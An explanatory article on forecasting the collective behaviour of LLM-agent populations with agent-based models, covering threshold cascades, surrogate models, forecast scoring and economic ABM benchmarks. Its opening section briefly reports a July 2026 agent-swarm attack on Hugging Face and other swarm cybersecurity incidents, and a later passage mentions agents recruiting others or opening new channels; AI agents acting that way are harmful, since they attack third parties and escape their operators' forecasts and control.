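# Quantitative forecasting with agent-based models of AI populations

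## Agent-based models, AI populations and what counts as a forecast

An agent-based model is a computer simulation that computes a group's behaviour from rules for how individual agents act and interact. The agents may stand for people, firms, animals or software. Social scientists took up the method in the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling used it to study how neighbourhoods become segregated. Economists and epidemiologists have since built their own agent-based models.

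A newer subject for agent-based modelling is the AI population, a set of AI agents that influence one another's behaviour. Many of these agents are LLM agents, which use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to make decisions. AI populations already exist outside the laboratory. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) cites social media platforms for AI agents and cybersecurity incidents involving swarms of them. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. People who run or oversee such agents would like to predict what a group of them will do, preferably in numbers.

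### One small run

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 LLM agents into an artificial town, Smallville, where news of a Valentine's party spread by word of mouth. By the end, 13 of the 25 had heard about the party, and 5 came. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) rebuilt the spread of that invitation as a small agent-based model with all the usual parts.

There are 25 agents, and each either has heard of the party or has not. A network records who knows whom. Itkin did not have Smallville's actual network and assumed about six acquaintances per agent. An agent who has heard tells an acquaintance with some probability, which is higher for close ties than for loose ones. If the probability is 0.3, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the news passes if the number is below 0.3. Agents who have just heard can then tell others. After two simulated days the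 run stops, and the modeller counts how many agents know. The count varies with the random draws, so the modeller repeats the run and takes the average or the whole spread of counts. Itkin's average was 11.4 agents.

With the rule for telling unchanged, the news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances instead of six, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone.

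The share of the town that hears about the party is an emergent behaviour, meaning a pattern in the group that no single agent's rule specifies. Consensus and cascades are other examples. Emergence is typical of complex adaptive systems, such as markets and immune systems, which have many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another. Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, lists four features of these systems: their parts act simultaneously, respond to signals they receive, combine simple routines into larger ones, and adapt over time by replacing rules that work badly. Holland argues that one cannot study the parts separately and add up the results, because their interactions also matter. For example, studying each agent's talkativeness separately could not distinguish a town where 7 agents hear about the party from one where 25 do.

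Whether an AI population fits this description depends on how strictly one interprets the fourth feature. The agents in Baumann and Starnini's experiments respond to one another, but each decision is a new query with no memory of earlier ones, so the rule behind it stays fixed. Agents that remember past interactions or undergo further training come closer to what Holland had in mind, and their decision rules may change after someone has measured them.

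Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, offer a general definition that covers the party and much larger models. There are many distinct agents. Each has variables that change (has it heard?) and attributes that do not, and the system as a whole has parameters, written θ, such as the numbers in the rule for telling. Leaving out variables that belong to the whole system, such as a price level, one can write the model as

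xₜ ~ P(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; a, θ)

where xₜ is the state of all the agents at time t and a stands for their fixed attributes. In words, the past, the attributes and the parameters together determine a probability distribution, and the computer draws the next state from it. The output of such a model is therefore a distribution of possible histories, which is convenient for anyone who wants a forecast.

### Three ways to model AI agents

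The oldest way to specify how agents behave is to write the rules by hand. A modeller might decide that an agent shares a post once a third of its contacts have shared it. Anyone can inspect that rule and trace why a run came out as it did. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a literature review, contrasts this with LLMs, whose decisions are hard to trace. But the modeller made the rule up. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) recounts that critics have long complained that agent-based models reflect their makers' assumptions more than anyone's actual behaviour. The same complaint applies when the agents are AIs, because the one-third threshold may have nothing to do with how a particular language model decides.

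A simulation can instead query a language model for every decision. Baumann and Starnini did this with mistral:7b, a small open model, for 1,000 agents on a simulated social network. Each prompt contained a political post and the number of accounts the agent followed that had already shared it, and the model answered YES or NO. They ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting sizes, for each of four posts on each of three networks, or 14,400 in total. Commercial models can be prohibitively expensive, and Itkin estimates that a single run with a thousand agents costs tens of dollars and takes tens of hours.

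A simulation of this kind is already an AI population, though a small and orderly one. Baumann and Starnini forecast the behavior of such a simulation with a model that takes less compute to run.

A surrogate is a small statistical model that replaces an LLM agent in a simulation and costs less to run. Baumann and Starnini built theirs by asking the language model each question 200 times and taking the share of YES answers as a probability. This gives a response function, which is the probability that an agent takes an action given what it is shown about the others. For example, when one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post in favour of gun ownership, the agent shared it with probability 0.82. For each of the other three posts, the probability was at most 0.23. The surrogate simulation draws at random using these probabilities instead of querying the language model. Itkin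 fits formulas with two to twelve parameters to a few hundred or a few thousand queries, and the queries for the whole study cost a few dollars. Sometimes the outcome can be calculated without a simulation by using mean-field theory, which replaces an agent's individual contacts with an average over the population.

A surrogate captures only the factors that the measurement varied. Baumann and Starnini list memory, persona, incentives and the choice of language model among the factors that can alter an agent's response, and leaving any of them out of the measurement may make the prediction inaccurate.

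Real designs often mix these approaches. AgentTorch, a million-agent epidemic model examined by Itkin, queries an LLM once for each demographic type and applies the answer to every agent of that type. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how to divide the work between LLMs and written rules as a central design question for the field.

Much of the work that puts LLMs inside agent-based models uses them to stand in for people rather than to forecast AI agents, so its results are judged against human behaviour. LLM agents differ from people in known ways. Larooij and Törnberg cite findings that language models tend towards exaggerated stereotypes when told to impersonate members of a social group, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that most studies comparing the two find less variation among LLM agents than among humans.

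Neither finding counts against a forecast of AI agents. If the agents in use are all alike, a good model should make them all alike. AI agents are also easier to measure than people. Outside small experiments, researchers can seldom measure directly how a person responds to the people around them, and people may behave differently in a laboratory. A forecaster can ask an LLM agent the same question repeatedly, and, as Baumann and Starnini point out, the same prompt produces the same behaviour in a measurement as in a population. This assumes the forecaster knows what prompt the agents will be given.

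### What makes a forecast quantitative

A quantitative forecast specifies a defined quantity, such as the share of agents that have shared a post; a horizon, such as the end of the tenth round; a probability for some outcome, or a distribution over all of them; and a score for judging the forecast. The claim that posts spread more easily on networks with a few very well-connected accounts gives only a direction. It may be correct and useful, but no single cascade could refute it. Meteorologists have long made such distinctions. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of the World Meteorological Organization, separates single-number forecasts (such as millimetres of rain) from probabilities and from worded outlooks, and lists different checks for each.

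An agent-based model gives probabilities with little extra work. If a post reaches at least half of the agents in 70 runs out of 100, the model's probability for that event is 70%. But this figure reflects only the randomness inside the model. In the party example, the average ranged from about 7 agents to about 19 depending on the number of acquaintances, which was uncertain. A modeller who fixed that number at six and reported the variation between runs as the whole uncertainty would greatly understate it.

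The most common way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For yes-or-no events, it is now usually defined as (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

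A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even a forecaster who is right that an event has a 70% chance will score 0.49 three times in ten, so forecasters should be judged on their average over many forecasts, which here is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 100% can expect a worse average of 0.30.

Two other scores are common. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Mean absolute error, which suits forecasts of a number, is the average absolute difference between the predicted and observed values.

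### Fitting a model and testing it

Calibrating a model means fitting its parameters to data. (Forecasters also use "calibration" to mean that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, a property less confusingly called reliability.) According to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, economists can take some parameters directly from measurements. For the rest, they run the model at many settings, compare a few summary numbers with the real ones, and keep the setting that comes closest.

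Suppose someone did this with the party. The published count was 13. Six acquaintances per agent gave 11.4 and ten gave about 19, so a value slightly above six would probably give 13. The match would not be evidence, because the modeller chose the value to produce it. Itkin observes that six to eight acquaintances is a realistic range whose results bracket the published count, and does not claim to match it exactly.

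Validation tests a model's output against held-out data, meaning data not used to build the model. For Smallville, these might come from a second party, or from another town whose network someone had recorded. Economists long accepted a weaker test, in which a model passed if it reproduced stylised facts, which are broad regularities such as the way two economic series move together. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe this older practice and warn that a model with many parameters can easily fit a handful of such facts. They would prefer modellers to calibrate on some years and forecast later ones.

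Passing such a test does not make a model suitable for every use. Larooij and Törnberg adopt the simulation researcher Robert Sargent's standard that a model's output must be accurate enough for the model's purpose, within its intended domain. For example, an error of two guests may not matter to a host but may be enough to refute a theory of how news travels.

A good score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast such as "the same as last time" that a model must beat to show that it adds anything. Itkin shows why with EconAgent, a simulated economy in which LLM households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Researchers often cite EconAgent for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises. The published correlation is −0.918. Itkin replaced the households' decisions about work with coin flips and got −0.998. By construction,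 output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many agents work, so the law appears regardless of how the agents decide whether to work.

The last distinction is between one-step prediction and a rollout. In one-step prediction, the model receives the recorded present state of the group and predicts an agent's next action. It then receives the next recorded state before predicting again, so its mistakes do not carry over. In a rollout, the simulation starts from the initial state and runs only on its own predictions, so an agent who wrongly hears of the party in the first hour can go on to tell others who should not have heard of it either. A forecast of the future has to be a rollout because future states have not been recorded. A high score is easier to get in one-step prediction, but it measures how well the model predicts the next action from a recorded state, not how well it forecasts.

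EconAgent also shows that these models tend to get the direction of a relationship right, but its strength varies with the language model. EconAgent's other well-known result is a Phillips curve, a tendency of inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher, and this one does depend on how the agents decide. The published correlation is −0.619. Itkin fitted surrogates to three related language models prompted to reason before each answer, and the surrogates produced correlations of −0.67, −0.78 and −0.84.

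Holland thought of exploratory simulations as defining "possibilities not actualities". Agent-based models have mostly been useful in this way, by showing which mechanisms can produce a pattern and which way it will shift when conditions change. What would it take to get trustworthy numbers from models that usually yield trends?

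## Which outcomes of an AI population can be forecast

Whether a model's numerical forecasts can be trusted depends on what is being forecast. In Baumann and Starnini's simulated network, for example, 1,000 LLM agents decide whether to share a post. A forecaster might try to predict the exact history of one run, including which agents share the post and in what order. A less ambitious target is the distribution of outcomes over repeated runs, such as the fraction of runs in which the post reaches at least half of the agents. A forecaster could also predict a tipping point, the value of a condition at which the group's outcome changes abruptly. Here that might be the number of initial sharers above which the post reaches almost everyone. Or the forecaster could predict only the direction of change after an intervention, such as whether the post would spread less if agents could not see how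 many others had shared it.

Sceptics often say that agent-based models can forecast only directions or trends. They have good arguments, but most of these apply much more strongly to forecasts of exact histories than to the other targets.

### One threshold out of a hundred

The sceptics' best example comes from sociology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, and the person with threshold 2 then sees two rioters and joins as well. The chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

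If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A pollster who had measured every threshold to within one unit would still not know whether to forecast 1 rioter or 100.

The evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with a mean of 25. He kept the mean fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around the mean. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2.

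The mathematics behind the jump is short. Let F(x) be the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the proportion rioting at time t. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) will be rioting at the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing at the first value where F(r) = r. When the spread is narrow, there is such a value at a handful of rioters, and the riot gets stuck there. At 12.2 this low stopping point disappears, and the next one is close to 100. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological reason why so slight a change in a crowd should matter so much.

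Friendships can also affect the outcome. In further simulations, people gave extra weight to what their friends did. Almost any pattern of friendships kept the riot from reaching 100 people, and for most settings the most common result was a single rioter. The altered crowd's outcome changed much less. It had one rioter before friendships were added and rarely more than five or ten afterwards, whatever the pattern. Sensitivity to detail therefore varies from group to group, and a modeller can check for it by making small changes to the model and running it again.

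### More grounds for doubt

Chance can have the same effect as a changed threshold. A process is path-dependent if early events limit what can happen later, so an accident near the start may decide the outcome. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) cites work by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which the idiosyncratic choices of early movers made it unpredictable which cultural products would win. Rerunning an identical group of LLM agents can also produce a different outcome.

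Another problem with fitting a model to past outcomes is that different sets of parameters may fit the same data equally well. Suppose a modeller has observed one crowd, in which one person rioted. The altered crowd described above would fit this observation, and so would a crowd of one troublemaker and 99 people who would never riot. If a newcomer with a threshold of 1 joined the altered crowd, the newcomer would fill the gap in thresholds and all 101 people would riot. In the other crowd, only the troublemaker and the newcomer would riot, so the two forecasts differ by 99 rioters even though both crowds fit the data.

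A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and those prices then influence the next predictions. This is called performative prediction. AI trading agents that read a forecast of a sell-off might sell earlier, or their operator might read it and switch them off.

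*Using Agent Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems* (2021) argues that novelty arising inside the system is a greater obstacle to prediction than complexity itself, and makes prediction futile beyond the immediate short term. A model needs a list of the things that can exist and the actions agents can take. If the agents invent an action that is not on the list, the model cannot give it a probability.

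### Explaining and predicting

Some modellers have responded to such difficulties by saying that a model need not be built to predict. The best-known statement of this view is Joshua Epstein's lecture *Why Model?* (2008), which lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including explaining, guiding data collection and training practitioners. Epstein helped to build an agent-based model of the ancient Anasazi society, which he considers explanatory without insisting that it predicts anything. He points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when and where the next one will strike.

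Within months, Thompson and Derr (2009) objected in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* that giving prediction a minor role in judging explanations contradicts centuries of scientific practice. They suspected that Epstein took his position because he mistakenly feared that agent-based models need defending against the charge that they do not necessarily forecast events.

The two sides are partly talking about different targets. Epstein's examples of failed prediction are the time and place of an earthquake, the next bolt of lightning and next year's flu strain, all details of a single history. Plate tectonics does predict that earthquakes are much more common along the edges of plates than in the middle. Epstein also allows that prediction "might well be feasible", particularly for stable distributions such as those of wealth or epidemic sizes. His list of purposes other than prediction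 includes setting plausible bounds on outcomes, which is close to forecasting. People who cite the lecture as a case against forecasting with agent-based models take it further than he did. Granovetter described the aim of his threshold model as predicting how many people would end up making each choice.

A model can predict an outcome without explaining it. Scientists used the gas laws to predict how the volume of a gas changes with temperature long before they could explain the change by the motion of molecules. Similarly, a surrogate for an LLM agent may forecast well how often the agent will share a post without showing why.

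Later critics have focused less on philosophy than on the lack of examples. In *Predicting Social Systems*, Edmonds, Polhill and Hales (2019) challenged colleagues to document any simulation that had predicted aspects of a complex social system. An early follow-up mentioned one possible case. The challenge was an informal appeal on a modellers' forum, so this is weak evidence that no other cases exist, but if the field had many clear successes, modellers would presumably have sent some in. In *The practice and rhetoric of prediction*, Edmonds (2023) argued that modellers want to claim predictive ability even though it is extremely hard to achieve for social and ecological systems, and that this sustains a rhetoric of prediction that doesn't match what is possible.

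### Pessimism about AI populations

Several writers have extended these doubts to AI. Kolt and colleagues describe AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems, and say such systems are inherently unpredictable and prone to rare but very large cascades. They want regulators to act early and keep adjusting their rules, because it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone properly understands an AI system's effects. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that minor changes in a network's agents or connections can dramatically change how the whole group behaves. They add that systems that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops, chaos and abrupt transitions.

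Some of the evidence in Kolt and colleagues concerns forecasts of what future models will be able to do. They note that OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had solved 2%, contrary to a leading mathematician's expectation. Forecasting a group of existing agents is different because the forecaster can measure those agents first.

Emergent outcomes can be easier to forecast than the term suggests. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as something that one cannot deduce from a system's single components. It explores scenarios, such as trading agents that destabilise an electricity market by copying one another, without trying to calculate how likely they are. The size of the riot fits this definition because nobody could deduce it from one person's threshold, yet anyone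 with the full list of thresholds and the rule for joining can compute it in a minute. Kolt and colleagues quote the economist Herbert Simon, who called inferring the properties of the whole in a complex system "not a trivial matter" but did not call it impossible.

Hammond and colleagues call for more open-ended simulations of AI agents and for studies of how well simulations match agents in real use.

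### Exact histories and distributions

A distribution of outcomes can be much easier to forecast than a single history, as an example from Granovetter shows. In a large city, 1% of the people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. The chance that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, in which case no riot starts. The chance that it contains exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1 is about 0.14, in which case the riot stops at one person. So about half of all crowds end with either no rioters or one.

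Suppose a forecaster knows this city's thresholds perfectly, but not who will turn up on a given day. The forecaster can only give today's crowd about a 50% chance of producing more than one rioter, which will score no better than a guess by someone who knows nothing about the city. But the forecaster can predict that about 500 of the next 1,000 crowds will produce more than one rioter, and chance will rarely move that count by more than 30 or so. The model can forecast this distribution because its calculation includes how sensitive each outcome is to who turns up. Such a forecast is more useful to an operator who runs thousands of similar groups than to one who has a single large population and will see only one outcome.

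Randomness in the agents themselves can even make a group easier to forecast. Macy and Evtushenko changed two things in the threshold model: people could leave the riot again, and they no longer followed their thresholds exactly. A person with threshold T, when L percent of the group is active, acts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a larger m means a sharper threshold. They used m = 0.2, which makes people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. In the altered riot, each of the two people with threshold 2 would now join a lone rioter with probability 0.45, so the riot would probably not stop at one.

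They then drew thresholds for 100 groups of 100 people from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, right at the tipping point. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With slightly noisy thresholds, every group reached full participation, mostly within 25 steps. Someone always acted a little before their threshold was met, which kept the group from stalling.

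LLM agents resemble the noisy crowd more than the exact one, since Baumann and Starnini's agents shared posts with some probability rather than at a fixed threshold. But Macy and Evtushenko found that groups of 10 remained hard to predict even with noise, because there were fewer chances for someone to act by mistake and prompt others to act. They also found that noise made outcomes less predictable under some conditions, where groups had too few instigators to get started. With exact thresholds these groups would reliably have failed, but with noise someone occasionally set them off by accident.

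Rare outcomes are a bigger problem when forecasting distributions. If a disastrous cascade has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per run, a set of 100 runs will miss it about nine times in ten. A surrogate that needs little compute can make 100,000 runs instead, but the agent queries used to build it may also have missed rare behaviour. With 200 queries per question, as in Baumann and Starnini's study, a response that an agent gives once in 1,000 times would be missing from about 82% of samples, and the surrogate would then never produce it.

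Different parameters can fit the same data, which is also a problem when forecasting distributions, because the wrong parameters will usually give the wrong distribution for conditions nobody has yet observed. Measuring LLM agents directly avoids much of this guesswork if the agents do not change afterwards. For example, the two crowds that looked alike would immediately give different answers if asked what they would do if they saw two others acting.

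### Tipping points

The jump in the size of the riot makes outcomes close to a tipping point hard to forecast, but it does not rule out forecasting the tipping point itself. If a forecaster estimates a mean threshold of 25 when the true value is 26, and the standard deviation is 12.5, Granovetter's equation gives nearly 100 rioters instead of about 4. But the same mistake puts the tipping point at a standard deviation of 12.2 instead of 12.9, an error of only about 5%. An operator who wants to keep a population well away from a sudden change may find the location of the tipping point more useful than a forecast of any particular outcome.

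In groups of limited size, the tipping point is blurred, as shown by the quarter of groups that succeeded at a standard deviation of 12.2. A forecaster therefore has to define its location, for instance as the value at which half of all runs end in full participation. The location also depends on whether agents follow their thresholds exactly. In the simulations by Macy and Evtushenko, groups with noisy thresholds were already past the tipping point at a standard deviation of 12.2. A forecaster who measured each agent's average threshold correctly but assumed that the agent followed it exactly would put the tipping point in the wrong place, and more runs of the model would not reveal the mistake.

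### Directions of change

A modeller can sometimes forecast the direction of a change while knowing little about the population. In Granovetter's model, lowering somebody's threshold never makes the riot smaller. It can only raise F or leave it unchanged, so there are at least as many rioters at every step as there would otherwise have been. This holds for every possible set of thresholds, so a modeller can forecast the direction without knowing which set is the true one. The newcomer with threshold 1 added rioters to both of the crowds that were indistinguishable in the data, 100 in one and 1 in the other.

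Other interventions can raise or lower an outcome, depending on the starting point. For example, an intervention might make the thresholds in a crowd more varied while leaving their average at 25. Raising the standard deviation from 12 to 13 takes the crowd over the tipping point, and the number of rioters goes from a handful to nearly 100. Raising it from 50 to 100 lowers the number from about 90 to about 66, because more people now have thresholds so high that they never join. If the effect of an intervention changes sign somewhere, the forecaster needs to know the numbers fairly well to get even the trend right, so the common advice to trust these models for trends and not for numbers is too simple.

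### Forecasts that people act on

Reactions to a forecast can make it wrong for any of the four targets, including the direction of change. This cannot happen if neither the agents nor their operators see the forecast before the outcome, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory. For example, an LLM agent whose prompt contains only a post and a count of shares cannot react to a forecast. Outside the laboratory, operators want forecasts in order to act on them. They therefore need conditional forecasts, such as one probability of a sell-off if nobody changes the agents' instructions and another if each agent may make only one trade a minute.

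A forecaster who has to publish a single number can include the reaction to it in the model. Let g(p) be the probability of a sell-off after the forecaster has announced probability p. A forecast that remains correct after publication must satisfy p = g(p). Suppose a sell-off has a probability of 80% if nobody expects it, and operators take more precautions the higher the forecast, so that g(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Announcing 80% would lower the true probability to 32%, but a forecast of 50% would remain correct. In practice, g is hard to estimate because it requires measuring how operators respond as well as how agents do.

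There is no similar remedy for novelty. If agents can write code, open new communication channels or recruit other agents, a model with a fixed list of actions may wrongly predict the distribution, the tipping point and the direction. Agents that can only answer YES or NO have far less room for novelty, which is one reason laboratory populations are easier to forecast. But *Using Agent Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems* argues that a model is already useful if it can rule out some future states, and does not treat prediction as impossible in principle. Short horizons also help because agents have less time to come up with anything new.

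### Writing a target that can be scored

A forecast can include precise numbers and still have a poorly defined target. *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, proposes simulating how human societies would adapt to AI, and says that good predictions should be specific, time-bound and falsifiable. It illustrates what the simulations might produce with results that it openly describes as invented. In one, between the third and fifth years, a "Social Cohesion Index" rises by 18% in a society with low inequality and falls by 32% in a society with high inequality. The index would be a bad target even with real figures, because the post does not say what goes into it, how to measure it, or how far the result could miss before the forecast counted as wrong.

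A better target, also invented, is whether a given post reaches at least 500 agents by the end of the tenth round in a population like Baumann and Starnini's. The forecast covers 100 new runs, each with 1,000 copies of one version of mistral:7b on a recorded network, with a fixed prompt. At the start of each run, 50 randomly chosen agents share the post. The forecaster gives the post a 70% probability of reaching the target in each run, and records this before the runs begin, along with the scoring rule and a baseline to beat. The baseline is 60%, the share of runs in which an earlier, similar post reached 500 agents.

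Suppose the post then reaches 500 agents in 64 of the 100 runs. If the true probability were 70%, the count would fall between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time, so 64 is compatible with the forecast, while 45 would not have been. But on this test the forecast did slightly worse than the baseline, with an average Brier score of 0.234 against 0.232.

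## How well agent-based models have forecast economies and epidemics

Economists have tested agent-based models of whole countries by using them to forecast a defined quantity over a fixed horizon and comparing the results with a baseline. The most influential test used a model of Austria. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* as the first agent-based model that could compete with standard models in forecasting gross domestic product (GDP), inflation and other national figures.

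### A simulated Austria

The model has one agent for each person and organisation in Austria, including about 4.7 million economically active people, 4.1 million inactive ones and the firms of 62 industries. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona explain that older economic models usually drew their agents' starting values from theoretical distributions. Such a model can behave like an economy in general, but it cannot start from the state of Austria's economy in a particular quarter.

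Poledna and colleagues took their starting values from the census, business registers, government accounts and input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. They calculated many of the parameters from the same sources. For example, they set the income tax rate for late 2010 at 21.34% so that the simulated payments matched the total the government had collected. At the start of each simulation, GDP and the size of every industry matched the official figures.

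Each step of the simulation is one quarter of a year. Firms and households extrapolate growth and inflation from recent values, and firms use these forecasts to set their prices and output. Firms then hire workers, borrow and sell. Customers pick sellers at random, but are more likely to pick firms that are large or have low prices. A firm that goes bankrupt lays off its workers, who then spend less at other firms. At the end of the quarter the program updates everyone's accounts, and every payment that leaves one account enters another. Exports, imports and government spending come from simple statistical formulas outside the model.

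The researchers started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. They ran it 500 times from each quarter, simulating up to three years ahead, and used the average of the runs as the forecast. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

Poledna and colleagues compared the model with four others. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series, such as GDP and exports, from one another's recent values. A vector error correction model (VECM) adds long-run relationships between the series. An AR(1) predicts each series only from its last value. A DSGE model, the type that central banks commonly use, computes an equilibrium among households and firms that plan ahead and understand how the economy works. The table shows the errors for GDP, roughly in percent. Some are calculated from the percentage differences they report.

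| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

In forecasts three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was about half that of the VAR. The VAR was a weak benchmark at that horizon, and the AR(1), which does not model firms, banks or households, did slightly better than the agent-based model. The VECM had the smallest error in every column.

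None of the agent-based model's differences from the VAR or the AR(1) on GDP was statistically significant. The 39 starting quarters provide limited independent evidence because their forecasts overlap and the whole period has room for only three separate three-year spans. The results support the claim that the model can compete with standard ones, but not that it is better.

The model also forecasts individual industries, and there the differences were larger. One quarter ahead, its error was 24% smaller than a VAR's in construction but 39% larger in real estate. At three years, its real estate error was 271% larger. Poledna and colleagues had expected the model to forecast poorly in industries driven by factors outside it, and they point out that the real estate figures partly reflect how statisticians estimate rents.

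### Forecasts made after the event

Poledna and colleagues produced all of these forecasts after the event. The forecasts were out-of-sample, meaning that a simulation starting in early 2012 used only figures for periods up to then. However, nobody could have run that simulation in 2012, because it used the final, revised figures, and Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late.

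The rival models also used revised data, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute size of the errors. Withholding data also doesn't stop modellers from being influenced by what they already know. Anyone who designs a model after 2019 knows that Austria had slow growth and low inflation in the 2010s, and may unintentionally choose rules that suit such a decade.

### Thirty-eight countries

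*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) tested the Austrian model more broadly. It covered all 38 members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, with forecasts starting from 20 quarters between 2013 and 2017. These forecasts were also made after the event. For GDP, the model's error was 3% larger than an AR(1)'s at one quarter and 10% larger at three years. For household consumption, it was 12% and 22% larger at the same horizons. For investment, the model's error was about 30% smaller than the AR(1)'s.

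Wiese and colleagues also built a successor, in which each agent stands for a thousand real ones and households can buy, sell and rent homes. Some of its parameters can't be looked up, such as how far a firm lets a shortage of workers limit its production plans, so the researchers fitted seven of them to data from 1990 to early 2013. With one of two fitting methods, the successor's error for GDP was 41% smaller than the AR(1)'s one quarter ahead and 62% smaller three years ahead. It beat the Austrian model in 33 of the 38 countries.

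Three of the seven parameters were switches that determined whether firms made their own growth forecasts, adjusted prices to demand for their own goods, and passed on changes in their own costs. The fitting procedure turned all three off in every country because the model matched past GDP growth best without these behaviours, even though they sound realistic.

The 62% figure calls for some caution because Wiese and colleagues calculated the error of each run separately and took the median, instead of averaging the runs into one forecast as had been done for Austria. If growth turns out to be 2% and a model's runs are spread evenly between 0% and 4%, their average is exactly right, but half of the runs miss by more than one percentage point. A model whose runs all cluster around 2% would score better, even if the wider spread better reflected what could have happened. Part of the successor's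 advantage may therefore come from having less random variation.

The last few three-year forecasts ran into 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic struck, but a few enormous errors barely change the median. The median is therefore a sensible measure of a model's typical performance, but it would be a poor way to judge a model meant to warn of crises.

A further comparison used Bayes factors, which compare how probable each model made the observed data. About 65% of them favoured the successor over the Austrian model. Wiese and colleagues think that one of their technical assumptions put their model at a disadvantage. Even so, this is a more modest success than the reductions in error suggest.

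### Central banks and a one-table model

The Bank of Canada developed its own version of the Austrian model, called CANVAS, and uses it to analyse monetary policy. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) describes a free version hosted by the Bank of Italy, which runs up to 43 times faster than the original code. Central banks may value such a model for simulating shocks in detail, so their interest in it is weak evidence of its accuracy.

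Meligrana and colleagues tested one variant on many EU countries, forecasting a year ahead from each quarter of the 2010s. It predicted investment more accurately than a simple autoregression in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression was often more accurate on GDP and inflation. The Austrian model had also done well on investment and poorly on GDP across the OECD, so this pattern is probably not an accident of one test.

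In *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, Jaraiz (2026) asked how little data a model needs. His simulation has about 2,000 workers and uses one input-output table, the size of the workforce and a normal rate of unemployment. Firms appear where demand is unmet and disappear when they run out of money. Once the simulated economy has settled to match the table, it runs freely for 12 months, and its growth is the forecast for the following year.

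For Austria in 2011 and from 2016 to 2019, which Jaraiz classes as normal years, the model's growth forecasts missed by an average of 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for a constant guess of 2%. But a forecaster does not know beforehand which years will be normal. Over all nine years from 2011 to 2019, the model missed by an average of 1.22 points, compared with 0.79 for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). On the growth figures that Jaraiz lists, guessing 2% every year would have missed by about 0.84, although the choice of 2% also benefits from hindsight.

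Of all the forecasts discussed so far, only the IMF's came out in the autumn before the year they predicted. The IMF had to use preliminary data and could not revise its method once the outcome was known. The agent-based model's forecasts were less accurate even though they had neither disadvantage.

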